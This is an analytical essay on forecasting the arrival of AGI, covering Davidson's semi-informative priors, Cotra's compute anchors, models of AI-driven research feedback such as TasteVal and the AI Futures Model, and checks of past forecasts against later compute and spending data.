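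The table also shows why Davidson's formula handles a ceiling badly. Its distribution has a long tail, so it can leave little probability above 10^41 FLOP only by putting most of it near the floor. Here the cumulative probability reaches 50% at 10^26 FLOP, which developers have already passed. Davidson recommends a log-uniform distribution, or a similar one, to anyone who believes there is a ceiling.

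His log-uniform figures count only physical compute, whereas Cotra's 10^41 is measured in effective compute, with 2020 as the base year. If algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year since 2020, a run of 10^27 FLOP at the end of 2026 is equivalent to about 7 × 10^29 with 2020 methods. If it keeps tripling, the run of 4 × 10^30 FLOP in 2036 is equivalent to nearly 2 × 10^38, and the probability of AGI by then rises from 19% to 52%. If efficiency gains slow to 2x a year from 2029, the probability is 43%. (These are original calculations too.) Whether to count algorithmic progress therefore matters more than anything else in this version, and a forecaster who uses Cotra's ceiling should probably count it.

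### Objections to the framework

A commenter on the forum version of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* argued that AI research has no clear-cut first trial, that such a trial couldn't have a sensible probability, and that the framework is therefore useless. The lack of a clear-cut first trial is a limited problem, because a forecaster who switches from years to months also picks a smaller first-trial probability, which keeps the forecast the same. With one virtual success, the first-trial probability only sets b, and a forecaster can skip it and ask directly how much effort would have given even odds of AGI. Davidson says much the same in an appendix, where he starts from the resulting distribution instead of from trials.

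The amount of effort that would give even odds of success is still a guess. Davidson thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction, and that alone moves the calendar-year result between about 1.5% and 9%.

The choice between percentages and absolute amounts also matters. If every researcher-year counted as one trial, regardless of how many came before, a growing field would run more trials each year, and the forecast probability would be concentrated within a few decades. After a thousand years of exponentially growing effort without success, the forecaster would still be as confident as ever of success in the next year. Davidson therefore rejected this definition.

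Another objection is that the chance per trial can't be constant. AGI was surely less likely in 1957 than in 1970, because researchers first had to develop much of what it depends on. Davidson agrees, and he tested a version in which AGI requires several independent tasks, each with its own unknown difficulty. He kept the probability of AGI in the first hundred years at 25%. The probability by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two tasks, and to 6.9% with a hundred. It rises because success in the early years becomes almost impossible, which shifts probability to later years. When researchers had to complete the steps in order, the yearly chance after 50 years was within a factor of about two of the original.

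These versions assume no knowledge of how many problems remain, so they allow that only one might be left. Someone who is confident that several independent problems remain should assign a much lower probability. Even under Laplace's generous rule, a problem that has resisted 64 years of work has a 20% chance of being solved by 2036, and the chance that three such problems are all solved by then is 0.8%. Full independence is an extreme assumption, though, because it means that researchers would learn nothing about the last three problems out of a thousand by solving the other 997.

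Davidson also considered whether the method would give too much probability to outlandish things, such as alchemists finding the philosopher's stone. He thinks the inputs prevent this. A forecaster would count many past failures because alchemists started centuries ago, expect few future trials because hardly anyone is still trying, and put a large weight on impossibility because most experts think the stone is impossible. This is a fair reply, but the result again depends on the forecaster's judgement about inputs.

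The most serious weakness is that the framework ignores what AI can do. Davidson left this out on purpose, to give people a starting point they could adjust. He warned that his probabilities for the next few years were too high, because the systems of 2020 were plainly far from AGI. For people who were sure AGI wouldn't arrive by 2025, he repeated the calculation on that assumption, and the central probability of AGI by 2036 fell from 8% to 4.6%.

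By the end of 2026, most of the evidence that the formula leaves out supports a higher probability. The formula gives 6.9% for the next ten years whether the best models can barely write a paragraph or can finish a day's programming unaided. A forecaster can account for these abilities with Bayes' rule, by estimating how much more likely they would be if AGI were coming by 2036 than if it weren't. A probability of 6.9% is odds of about 1 to 13.5. If today's abilities are five times as likely with AGI coming by 2036, the probability rises to 27%, and if they are ten times as likely, it rises to 43%. The growth of compute and research can't be used to determine which multiple is right, and the choice changes the answer more than most of the inputs in Davidson's framework do.

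## Allowing for AI systems that do research themselves

A laboratory's headcount is a fair measure of its research effort only while people do the research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's early staff wrote their own code, but that coding agents have been able to write and edit whole files since 2025. Until June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer hours than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on them at OpenAI's customer prices.

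Nobody knows how much human work a day of agent time replaces. If it replaces a full day, 1,000 researchers with 3.1 agent-days each do the work of 4,100 people, but if it replaces a tenth of a day, the figure is 1,310. Agents and people also do different work. Over half of the 4–8 hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote.

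Because AI agents run on chips, research labour now depends partly on compute, so a forecaster can't project the two separately. More effective compute produces better AI, which does more research and earns more money, and both increase effective compute. The arrival formula assumes a constant growth rate, so it can't represent this loop. The forecaster has to calculate one period at a time, using each period's results as the next period's inputs.

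### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson built a model of this kind in 2023, in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. Like Cotra's, it starts from the effective compute needed to train AGI. It then divides AI software and hardware research into many tasks and assumes that AI can do a growing share of them as effective compute rises. The forecaster also has to choose the gap, which is how much more effective compute it takes to automate 100% of the tasks than to automate 20%.

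For each period, the model works through roughly these steps:

1. Investment and chip prices determine physical compute. Multiplying it by software efficiency gives effective compute.
2. Effective compute determines the share of tasks that AI can do.
3. That share, the compute available to run AI workers, and the compute available for experiments determine the total research input.
4. A version of the Jones equation converts research input into better software and chips.
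5. Investors spend more as AI becomes more useful, which increases physical compute in the next period.

With Davidson's settings the model gave AGI in 2040, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. (Newer data on compute and algorithms bring that forward.)

A simplified calculation shows how much the research loop can matter. Suppose every research project needs all the tasks, and AI does its share instantly. People then spend all their time on the remaining tasks, so they get 1.25 times as much done when AI does 20% of the tasks, twice as much when it does half, and ten times as much when it does 90%. Suppose also that physical compute grows 4x a year, that algorithms would improve 3x a year without AI's help, and that AI takes over an equal share of tasks with each order of magnitude.

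| What limits research | Years from 20% to 100% with a gap of 10,000x | With a gap of 100x |
|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Labour and experiment compute equally | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Labour only | 2.1 | 1.0 |

These figures leave out rising investment, which would shorten the times, and the extra difficulty of finding ideas when progress is faster, which would lengthen them. The size of the gap matters at least as much as the feedback, and Davidson had little evidence for his estimate of it.

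The share of tasks automated is also hard to observe. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated how far current AI automates each, from 0 to 5. This is useful for tracking change, but counting automated tasks doesn't measure how much working time they used to take. If AI does 55 of 60 tasks and people used to spend half their time on the other five, research goes at most twice as fast.

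### GATE and the AI Futures Model

Epoch AI's GATE, released in 2025, keeps the compute threshold and the gradual automation of tasks but places them in a model of the whole economy. Investors in the model weigh the returns from buying more chips against spending the money on consumption now, so spending on compute depends on what AI is expected to earn. With the median settings, AGI arrives in the model in 2034.

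The AI Futures Model, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues released in December 2025, extrapolates METR's time horizons instead of using a comparison with the brain. It uses them to estimate how much effective compute AI would need to be able to replace a laboratory's entire coding staff. The developers have to guess what time horizon this would require. They also allow time horizons to grow faster than exponentially, reasoning that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon.

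After the automation of coding, the model covers the automation of research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Once AI matches the best human researcher at this, people no longer contribute to the research, and the model calculates how fast AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence. Superintelligence here means AI that is twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional at virtually all cognitive tasks.

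| Model and settings | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | AGI | 2040 |
| GATE, median settings | AGI | 2034 |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025, Lifland's settings | Full automation of coding | Late 2030 |
| AI Futures Model, August 2026, Kokotajlo's settings | Superintelligence | Mid-2030 |

The last two rows use different people's settings, so the gap between them doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. Lifland's own median for automated coding, mid-2032, differs from his model's result mainly because he allowed for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of data.

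The December 2025 version put full coding automation about three to five years later than the same group's previous model did, in significant part because it used a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point. Changing this assumption about feedback moved the forecast by several years without any slowdown in compute or algorithms, and the assumption has less data behind it than any other part of the model.

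### When progress accelerates on fixed hardware

If AI does all the research, progress might keep getting faster even without more chips. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), a report for the research group Forethought, examines when this would happen.

Doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, but each doubling is normally harder to find than the last. Progress accelerates if the number of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty. In Eth and Davidson's model, this requires r > 1, where r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.

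The dividing line is 1 because when r is exactly 1, every doubling of efficiency takes the same time. Each doubling takes twice as much research as the last, but there are also twice as many AI researchers to do it. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Time needed, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
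|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2.5x | 1.26x | 17 years |
| 1 | 2x | 1x | 5 years |
| 1.7 | 1.5x | 0.75x | 23 months |
| 3 | 1.26x | 0.63x | 16 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times more efficient. Nobody knows whether that much improvement is possible on fixed hardware, and r could fall along the way as researchers use up the easier ideas.

Eth and Davidson argue that r is probably above 1. In image recognition, for example, the compute needed to run a system of a given quality fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. They compare gains like this with growth in the number of researchers and find that efficiency has probably grown faster. They conclude that the first AI able to do all AI research could lead to dramatically better AI within months.

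Historical values of r are probably too high for this purpose, because researchers had more hardware each year and could look for methods that work only at the new scale. With a fixed number of chips, they would run out of new scales to explore. OpenAI's ImageNet study avoids much of this problem by holding performance fixed, and it gives a doubling time of 16 months, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 9. That difference alone reduces an r of 3 to about 1.7.

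### Is labour or experiment compute the limit?

The larger problem is that r is calculated as if researchers produced all the progress, although their experiment compute was growing too. In an online exchange with METR's Thomas Kwa, one of the AI Futures Model's developers calculated r from OpenAI's figures. Since January 2023, OpenAI's headcount had grown an estimated 2.3x a year and its experiment compute 3.7x, while algorithms had improved about 10x a year. That makes r log(10) / log(2.3), or 2.8, if all the progress came from researchers, and log(10) / log(3.7), or 1.8, if it all came from compute.

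Both are above 1, but the 1.8 doesn't support acceleration on fixed hardware. If compute produced all the progress, then adding AI researchers without adding chips would achieve nothing. What matters is the return to labour alone:

r for labour = w × log(algorithms) / [w × log(headcount) + (1 − w) × log(compute)]

Here w is the weight of labour in research, from 0 to 1, and the logarithms are taken of the yearly growth factors. The table shows an original calculation that applies this formula to OpenAI's figures and includes the slower estimates of algorithmic progress for comparison.

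| Yearly algorithmic gain | r if labour has all the weight | r for labour if the weights are equal | Weight labour needs for r to reach 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 1.3 | 0.5 | 83% |
| 6x | 2.2 | 0.8 | 58% |
| 10x | 2.8 | 1.1 | 47% |

So acceleration depends on both a high estimate of algorithmic progress and a large role for labour. Kwa doubted the 10x figure because different ways of estimating algorithmic progress give such different results. His own figures were a 3x gain from 5x more compute and about 3x more labour each year, which makes r only 1 even if the whole gain is attributed to labour.

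Eth and Davidson respond to the shortage of compute for experiments by arguing that better algorithms make experiments need less compute, so a fixed number of chips can run more of them every year. They add that although a new model may take months to train, developers can use some of the efficiency gain to train it faster.

This works if small experiments are informative enough. If researchers have to test ideas on models close to the size of the best ones, doubling the efficiency of algorithms lets them experiment on better models but not run more experiments, because the best models improve at the same rate.

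#### How well labour replaces compute

Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, which is how strongly companies switch between inputs when relative prices change. If the elasticity is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If it is below 1, a fixed amount of compute caps research however much labour there is.

Suppose AI makes research labour a hundred times more plentiful, compute stays fixed, and the two inputs mattered equally to begin with.

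| Elasticity | Research output with 100 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1x | 1x |
| 0.5 | 2x | 2x |
| 1 | 10x | No limit |
| 2.58 | 35x | No limit |

The first and last values are roughly what Whitfill and Wu found in 2025. Their simpler model gave 2.58. Their other model, in which experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, gave −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from 0.

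The same spending data gives two different answers about whether compute can replace researchers, depending on how compute is measured. The price of a FLOP fell sharply relative to researchers' wages, and companies bought so much more compute that its share of their budgets rose, as one would expect if compute can replace people. But an experiment near the size of the largest models became more expensive, and companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments, which suggests that researchers could not replace them.

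Whitfill and Wu lean towards the version in which compute is a bottleneck, but not strongly. They had to assume that the ratio of research to training compute reported for OpenAI in 2024 held for every company in every year. If that ratio has changed a lot, the estimate near 0 could be badly wrong.

Some kinds of research labour are also limited more by experiments than others. An unlimited supply of programmers would still have to wait for experiments to finish, but a researcher with better taste learns more from each one. This is why the AI Futures Model gives research taste a large role after AI has automated coding. In its fastest scenarios, improvements in taste alone make each doubling of AI's contribution faster than the last. Its developers call this a taste-only singularity.

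#### A threshold from current data

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI already speeds up AI research enough for progress to accelerate without any growth in staff or chips. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They estimate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on AI engineers' reports of their own productivity, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared.

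Feedback below the threshold can still bring AGI forward by years. The acceleration would fade if companies stopped adding people and chips, but they show no sign of stopping. Both numbers are rough. The 9% is based largely on people's impressions of their own work, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain has been rising. In a note for METR (2026), two of them list several bottlenecks that could end an acceleration, including data and experiments, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

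### How well AI does research now

Cunningham and colleagues left research taste for later work. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured part of it, the ability to design experiments and learn from the results. They wrote eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model, and kept them secret so that no model could have trained on them. The model under test described the experiments it wanted to run. A separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code and ran the experiments, so the tested models' coding ability had little effect on the comparison. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip and could last up to 120 hours in total.

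They also recruited 24 human experts, who used the same coding agent and budgets. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Twenty AI models made six attempts per task.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, at 2.3 times the compute efficiency of the expert baseline, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. That is like needing about 17 hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert 40. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, mostly because of salaries.

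The models' compute efficiency relative to the experts doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that. But their final scores, regardless of how quickly they reached them, doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no clear acceleration. Compute efficiency is the better trend to extend in a forecast that treats experiments as the bottleneck, but the three-month doubling time is based on less than a year of data.

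Real research is also messier than these tasks, which gave quick and reliable scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, though with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant. The experts had known the scoring method, so the 0.54 figure is biased against the model.

#### What TasteVal does to the forecasts

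Jaffe and Sherburn put their result into the AI Futures Model, using Kokotajlo's August 2026 settings. In those settings, Kokotajlo assumed that research taste doubles about every 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. TasteVal suggests it doubles every 4.6 points.

| | Kokotajlo's settings | With TasteVal's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median date for superintelligence | Mid-2030 | Late 2028 |
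| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

They describe this as a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the recent trend continues, that the trend holds in labs running far larger experiments, and that AI gets better at choosing problems as fast as it gets better at designing experiments. TasteVal didn't test how well AI chooses problems.

They also added research taste to Cunningham and colleagues' model. If AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people, progress sustains itself across most of the range of estimates. If a third of the money still goes to people, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of the range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. A laboratory that has automated most of its research may therefore still be far from self-sustaining progress.

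#### Tests that require new ideas

AI has done worse on open-ended research, where it has to come up with its own approach. A team based mainly at Princeton, including Peter Kirgis, Andrew Schwartz and Stephan Rabanser, gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars to write their own papers (*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, 2026). The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. Some of the directions the agents proposed impressed them, but the agents soon dropped these after trying them on poor or synthetic data. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious goals within a day and left more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. These are only two cases, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach.

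Prime Intellect, an AI company, had AI agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun without internet access. It found no fundamentally new methods in their work, though Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the other models.

TasteVal's results help reconcile these findings with the models' high efficiency. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the models' final submissions. None contained a newly invented component, and neither did the human experts' submissions. Most of them combined published methods, so a researcher can evidently do well at this kind of work without inventing anything.

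How much this limits feedback depends on how much algorithmic progress comes from rare inventions. Gundlach's attempt to trace past efficiency gains suggests that the share could be large, because much of the total gain came from the switch to the transformer. But AI has solved major open problems in mathematics, so it can produce new ideas when it can check whether they work. An idea for training a large model takes much longer to check, and each check uses scarce compute.

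AI systems have also had trouble with ordinary work. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed a test of six models on real tasks from Epoch's staff. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that led its capabilities index.

### When a forecast without feedback is still usable

AI's help with research can only make AGI arrive sooner, so a forecast that ignores this help can still give a latest date for AGI but not an earliest one.

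Whether a central estimate should include the speed-up from automated research depends on how much research AI will do before the forecast date. With 20% of tasks automated, the simple calculation above gives a speed-up of at most 1.25 times, which is small next to the uncertainty in algorithmic progress. Once AI does half the work, the speed-up can reach 2 times, which is large enough to include.

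Multiplying the pace of algorithmic progress is a quick way to check how far the date moves. This table gives the years needed for effective compute to grow from 10^26 to 10^30 FLOP, if algorithms improve 3x a year at the normal pace.

| Pace of algorithmic progress | Physical compute grows 4x a year | Physical compute grows 1.56x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.7 | 6.0 |
| Twice as fast | 2.6 | 3.5 |
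| Five times as fast | 1.3 | 1.6 |

Feedback matters more when chip supply slows, because more of the growth has to come from algorithms. But a shortage of chips would leave less compute for experiments, so a fivefold speed-up is much less plausible in the right-hand column.

Forecasters also need to avoid counting AI's help twice. METR estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic doubled and that about 80% of the increase was due to AI, which implies that AI had already made progress around 1.8 times as fast. A trend fitted to 2026 data includes that speed-up, so forecasters who extend it should add only the further speed-up they expect. To model all of AI's contribution, they should start from an older trend.

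Forecasters who wait for released models to improve faster before adding feedback would add it too late. METR points out that this evidence appears only after a laboratory has built the improvements into a model. Laboratories could publish two measures that should change earlier, the amount of research that agents complete without human help and the experiment compute needed for a given gain.

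## Checking past forecasts against what happened

Anyone can check a forecast of compute or spending once its date passes. The arrival date of AGI is still unknown, and a forecaster who was right about compute and spending may be wrong about when AGI will arrive, or vice versa.

### Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg

| Forecast | Hardware level | When it was reached | AI at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 instructions per second for $1,000 in the 2020s | About 2023 | GPT-4, which ran on far more expensive machines |
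| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000 around 2023 | Not yet by 2023, when $1,000 bought about 1/250 of that | GPT-4 |
| Legg, 2009 | A supercomputer with 10^18 FLOP per second by 2020 | 2022 | ChatGPT came out that year |

The forum post *Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* extends Kurzweil's chart of computing prices to 2023 with a graphics card, the AMD RX 7600. The card cost $269 at launch and does about 2 × 10^13 FLOP per second, so $1,000 bought roughly 8 × 10^13. Moravec's hardware forecast was therefore very good for one made 25 years ahead. (An instruction isn't quite a FLOP and a graphics card isn't a whole computer, but the comparison is only meant to be rough.)

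Moravec's threshold of 10^14 operations per second turned out not to correspond to any particular level of AI ability. Supercomputers passed it by 2005, when AI could do very little. By the time $1,000 could buy nearly that much computing power, GPT-4 could write essays and short programs but couldn't carry out a long project.

Kurzweil did much worse on hardware. If computing per dollar keeps improving at the recent rate of 1.49x a year, $1,000 won't buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second until about 2037. But *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that around 2000, Kurzweil and Legg both predicted AGI in the late 2020s. If AGI arrives then, Kurzweil will have been right about the date, even though he expected the hardware behind it more than a decade too early.

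Legg missed the hardware date by only two years. His most likely year for AGI, 2025, has passed, but his 90% range runs to 2036, so his forecast hasn't failed.

### Cotra's inputs

Cotra's 2020 report is easier to check because she gave a number for nearly every input. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion by 2025. According to Epoch AI's illustrated guide to the report, she assumed spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest national economy's output. She also assumed that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020 and that this amount would double every 2.5 years.

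Together these assumptions give a training run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. The largest known run that year, Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is close for a five-year forecast of physical compute.

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) concluded that the FLOP per dollar she had assumed in 2020 was nearly ten times too low. She had used an old chip when a new one was 2 to 3 times as powerful, ignored discounts that cut prices by a factor of 2 to 3 for large customers, and assumed that chips ran at a third of their peak speed when they had reached about half. She also became less confident in her assumption that someone would do a $1 billion training run by 2025.

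The price correction may not have been an improvement. The rental prices and utilisation that Denain and Wu assume imply 2 to 8 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, which fits her original forecast for 2025 but is well below her corrected one of 3.8 × 10^18. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar found even the corrected figure too low compared with an Epoch AI estimate from 2023. The two comparisons probably use different definitions of price, since buying a chip and running it for years costs less than renting it by the hour.

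| Input | Cotra, 2020 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run in 2025 | $1 billion | $0.6 to $2.8 billion for Grok 4 at rental prices |
| Growth in that cost after 2025 | 1.41x a year | 3.5x a year |
| Growth in FLOP per dollar | 1.32x a year | 1.49x a year |
| Growth in run length | Not forecast | 1.4x a year since 2020 |
| Algorithmic progress | About 1.3x a year | 3x a year, or 6x on a newer estimate |

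In his Astral Codex Ten retrospective, Scott Alexander counts the length of training runs as something Cotra left out. But Cotra forecast the cost of a training run, which already allows for longer runs. Longer runs would be an extra source of compute if she had instead forecast spending on chips and data centres.

Her largest error was in estimating algorithmic progress. She started from OpenAI's study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. A colleague's summary of an older study of six fields suggested a halving time of 13 to 36 months. She then assumed a slower halving time of two to three and a half years, because researchers can directly optimise for a narrow benchmark but can't yet do so for transformative AI, which might also need progress on several separate problems.

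A halving every 16 months is a 1.68x gain per year. On a logarithmic scale, a little under a third of the gap between Cotra's 1.3x and the later 3x comes from her downward adjustment, and the rest comes from the image-recognition data itself. Alexander explains the latter part by arguing that researchers had already found most of the easy gains on an old image test, while frontier methods still had a lot of room to improve. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this input than on any other and that readers might well want to change it.

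### Two figures for the old growth rate

Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, and that it grew 10.7x. John Crox, who updated Davidson's model in 2025, puts the old rate at about 2.5x and the new one at about 12x.

Crox's 2.5x comes from the default settings of Davidson's interactive model. Each year, the share of world output spent on chips grows 19%, the share of those chips used for AI training grows 55%, and world output grows 3%. Multiplying these gives 1.9x. Better software multiplies that by about 1.24, and slowly improving chips bring the total to roughly 2.5x.

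Alexander's figure for algorithms, 1.3x, is nearly the same, so the disagreement has to be about physical compute. His total implies that physical compute grows 2.8x a year, compared with about 2x in Crox's, probably because they describe different periods. Spending has to grow 2.9x a year to get from GPT-3, at $4.6 million, to a $1 billion run in 2025, and Cotra expected it to grow only 1.41x a year after that. Her effective compute therefore grows about 5x a year until 2025 and 2.4x a year afterwards. The average for 2020 to 2030 is 3.5x, close to Alexander's number.

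For explaining a forecast of 2050, the lower rate is more useful, because most of the years in the forecast come after 2025. (Alexander also gives 3.6x as the measured growth in physical compute, so the same number appears in his article for two different things.)

### How the errors add up to twenty years

A simplified version of Cotra's model shows how much each input matters. It uses her spending path, in which spending reaches a cap of 1% of US output around 2042, and sets the threshold at 10^35 FLOP with 2020 methods, at the high end of where her combined median lies. With her growth rates, effective compute reaches the threshold in 2047, a few years before her median date. Each row below changes only the input it names.

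| Change | Year effective compute reaches 10^35 FLOP |
|---|---|
| None | 2047 |
| Spending grows 3.5x a year until 2028 | 2047 |
| FLOP per dollar starts 9.4 times higher | 2043 |
| FLOP per dollar grows 1.49x a year | 2042 |
| Algorithms improve 1.68x a year, as in the image-recognition study | 2040 |
| Algorithms improve 3x a year | 2033 |
| Faster spending, 1.49x for FLOP per dollar and 3x for algorithms | 2031 |

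These are original calculations, and they leave out Cotra's limits on how far algorithms and chips could improve. They support Alexander's view that one parameter caused most of the error. Correcting the algorithmic progress parameter moves the date by 14 years, while correcting any other moves it by at most five.

Faster spending alone makes no difference because spending reaches the cap before 2047 either way. Slower spending would matter a lot, so a forecaster who tests an input in only one direction can badly misjudge its importance.

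### Crox's update of Davidson's model

Alexander reports that putting Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model moves AGI to 2030. Crox made a second change that mattered at least as much.

The new growth rates alone moved the model's date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. (Alexander gives 2043 as Davidson's original median.) Crox then lowered the threshold from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, measured with 2022 methods. He assumed that the best systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and used Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude. The lower threshold alone gave 2032, and both changes together gave late 2028. Crox's overall figure of about 2030 is an average that includes slower scenarios, in which compute growth tails off.

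| Scenario | AI research tasks automated in 2024 | Gap from 1% to 100% | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10% | 4.5 orders of magnitude | 2026 |
| Central | 2.5% | 6 | 2027 to 2028 |
| Conservative | 1% | 8 | 2035 |

More than half of the move to 2028 depends on the 2.5% figure, which is Crox's judgement. Tests of AI on research engineering and interviews with researchers support it, but that evidence is much weaker than the measurements behind the growth rates, which are themselves uncertain.

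With less than a month of 2026 left, the aggressive scenario has failed. In the central scenario, AI automates at least 20% of AI research tasks by the end of 2026. That could well be true, but nobody has a good way to measure it.

### Forecasts that growth would slow

Cotra was too cautious about growth, and some later forecasters were much more cautious. In 2022, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warned that AI's use of computing power couldn't keep growing at the rate of the previous decade, and that the slowdown might already have begun. It cited the expense of training, the limited supply of AI chips, and congestion between processors during very large runs.

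Whether growth slowed depends on which earlier rate one uses. OpenAI's 2018 analysis, which CSET cites, found that compute doubled about every three and a half months, or grew roughly 10x a year. Growth since 2020 has been far slower than that, but Epoch AI found that OpenAI's estimate was too high and that the trend was already breaking when OpenAI published it. CSET also says that one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as a famous 2012 model, or growth of 5.3x a year. Training compute for frontier language models has since grown about 5x a year, so compared with that earlier rate, growth had barely slowed by 2025.

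CSET's first two reasons are largely the ones forecasters now give for expecting a slowdown around 2028. The limits were real, but CSET underestimated how much money companies would spend before reaching them. This mattered because CSET advised governments to put less weight on computing power and more on training researchers.

#### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record at prediction) and 89 experts on various existential risks. Their median forecasts for several of Cotra's inputs were much lower than hers.

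| | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by the end of 2024 |
| Time for that cost to double afterwards | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

(Cotra's 2.5 years for spending is an average that includes slower growth late in the century. The superforecasters' figure for algorithms is for image recognition only.)

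The $35 million forecast was already too low when the tournament closed. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-4's training had cost about $50 million by August 2022, though outsiders couldn't have known that. The forecasters made a worse mistake on the growth rate, because they had plenty of data on past spending. Hadshar reports a range of 6% to 11% a year for the superforecasters and 6% to 20% for the experts, while Epoch AI had found that costs roughly tripled each year from 2009 to 2022.

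The forecasters' written arguments help explain this. Some thought training costs had been stable at around $10 million for years, while others thought the growth in costs was unsustainable. Many multiplied the current cost by a modest factor. It's reasonable to argue that growth can't continue forever, but that doesn't establish when it will stop, and these forecasts implied it would stop almost at once.

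Hadshar put the superforecasters' medians into Cotra's model, which moved the median date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2090. Doing the same with Epoch AI's Direct Approach moved it from 2036 to 2065. In both cases, slower growth in spending was the largest cause of the later date. The superforecasters themselves were more sceptical, giving transformative AI a 3.75% chance by 2070. They also gave a 3% chance that the economic growth implied by transformative AI would happen by 2100. These two forecasts are inconsistent, because the chance of that growth by 2100 can't be lower than the chance of transformative AI by 2070.

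By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results AI achieved on four benchmarks, while experts in the field had given 24.6%. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The participants overestimated progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

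Across all the subjects, neither individual forecasters nor the median of the whole group did better than a program that extended the current trend. This is some evidence for starting from trends when forecasting inputs. It isn't strong, partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly, which are easy for such a program to predict.

#### Davidson's $100 million run

In 2021, Davidson's cautious assumption was that the largest training run in 2036 would cost $100 million. Estimates of the cost of training GPT-4 in 2022 range from about $40 million to $50 million. If the cost of the largest run then tripled each year, it passed $100 million in 2023. Epoch AI estimated that the largest run of 2023 cost only $61 million, which would move the date to 2024. In 2025, Grok 4 cost well over $100 million to train, even at the lowest plausible price. So developers reached Davidson's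 figure about twelve years early.

Davidson meant the number as a low case and gave equal weight to a $100 billion run, so he can't be faulted in the way the tournament's participants can. But the low case proved too low within three years, so the reasons for setting it there weren't good.

### Explanations for Cotra's late date

Calling Cotra's forecast twenty years late assumes that AGI will arrive around 2030, which nobody has yet observed. People are comparing her 2050 date with newer forecasts, some of which, like Crox's, use a corrected version of the same method. If AGI arrives in 2048, her date will have been very accurate even though her growth rates were wrong.

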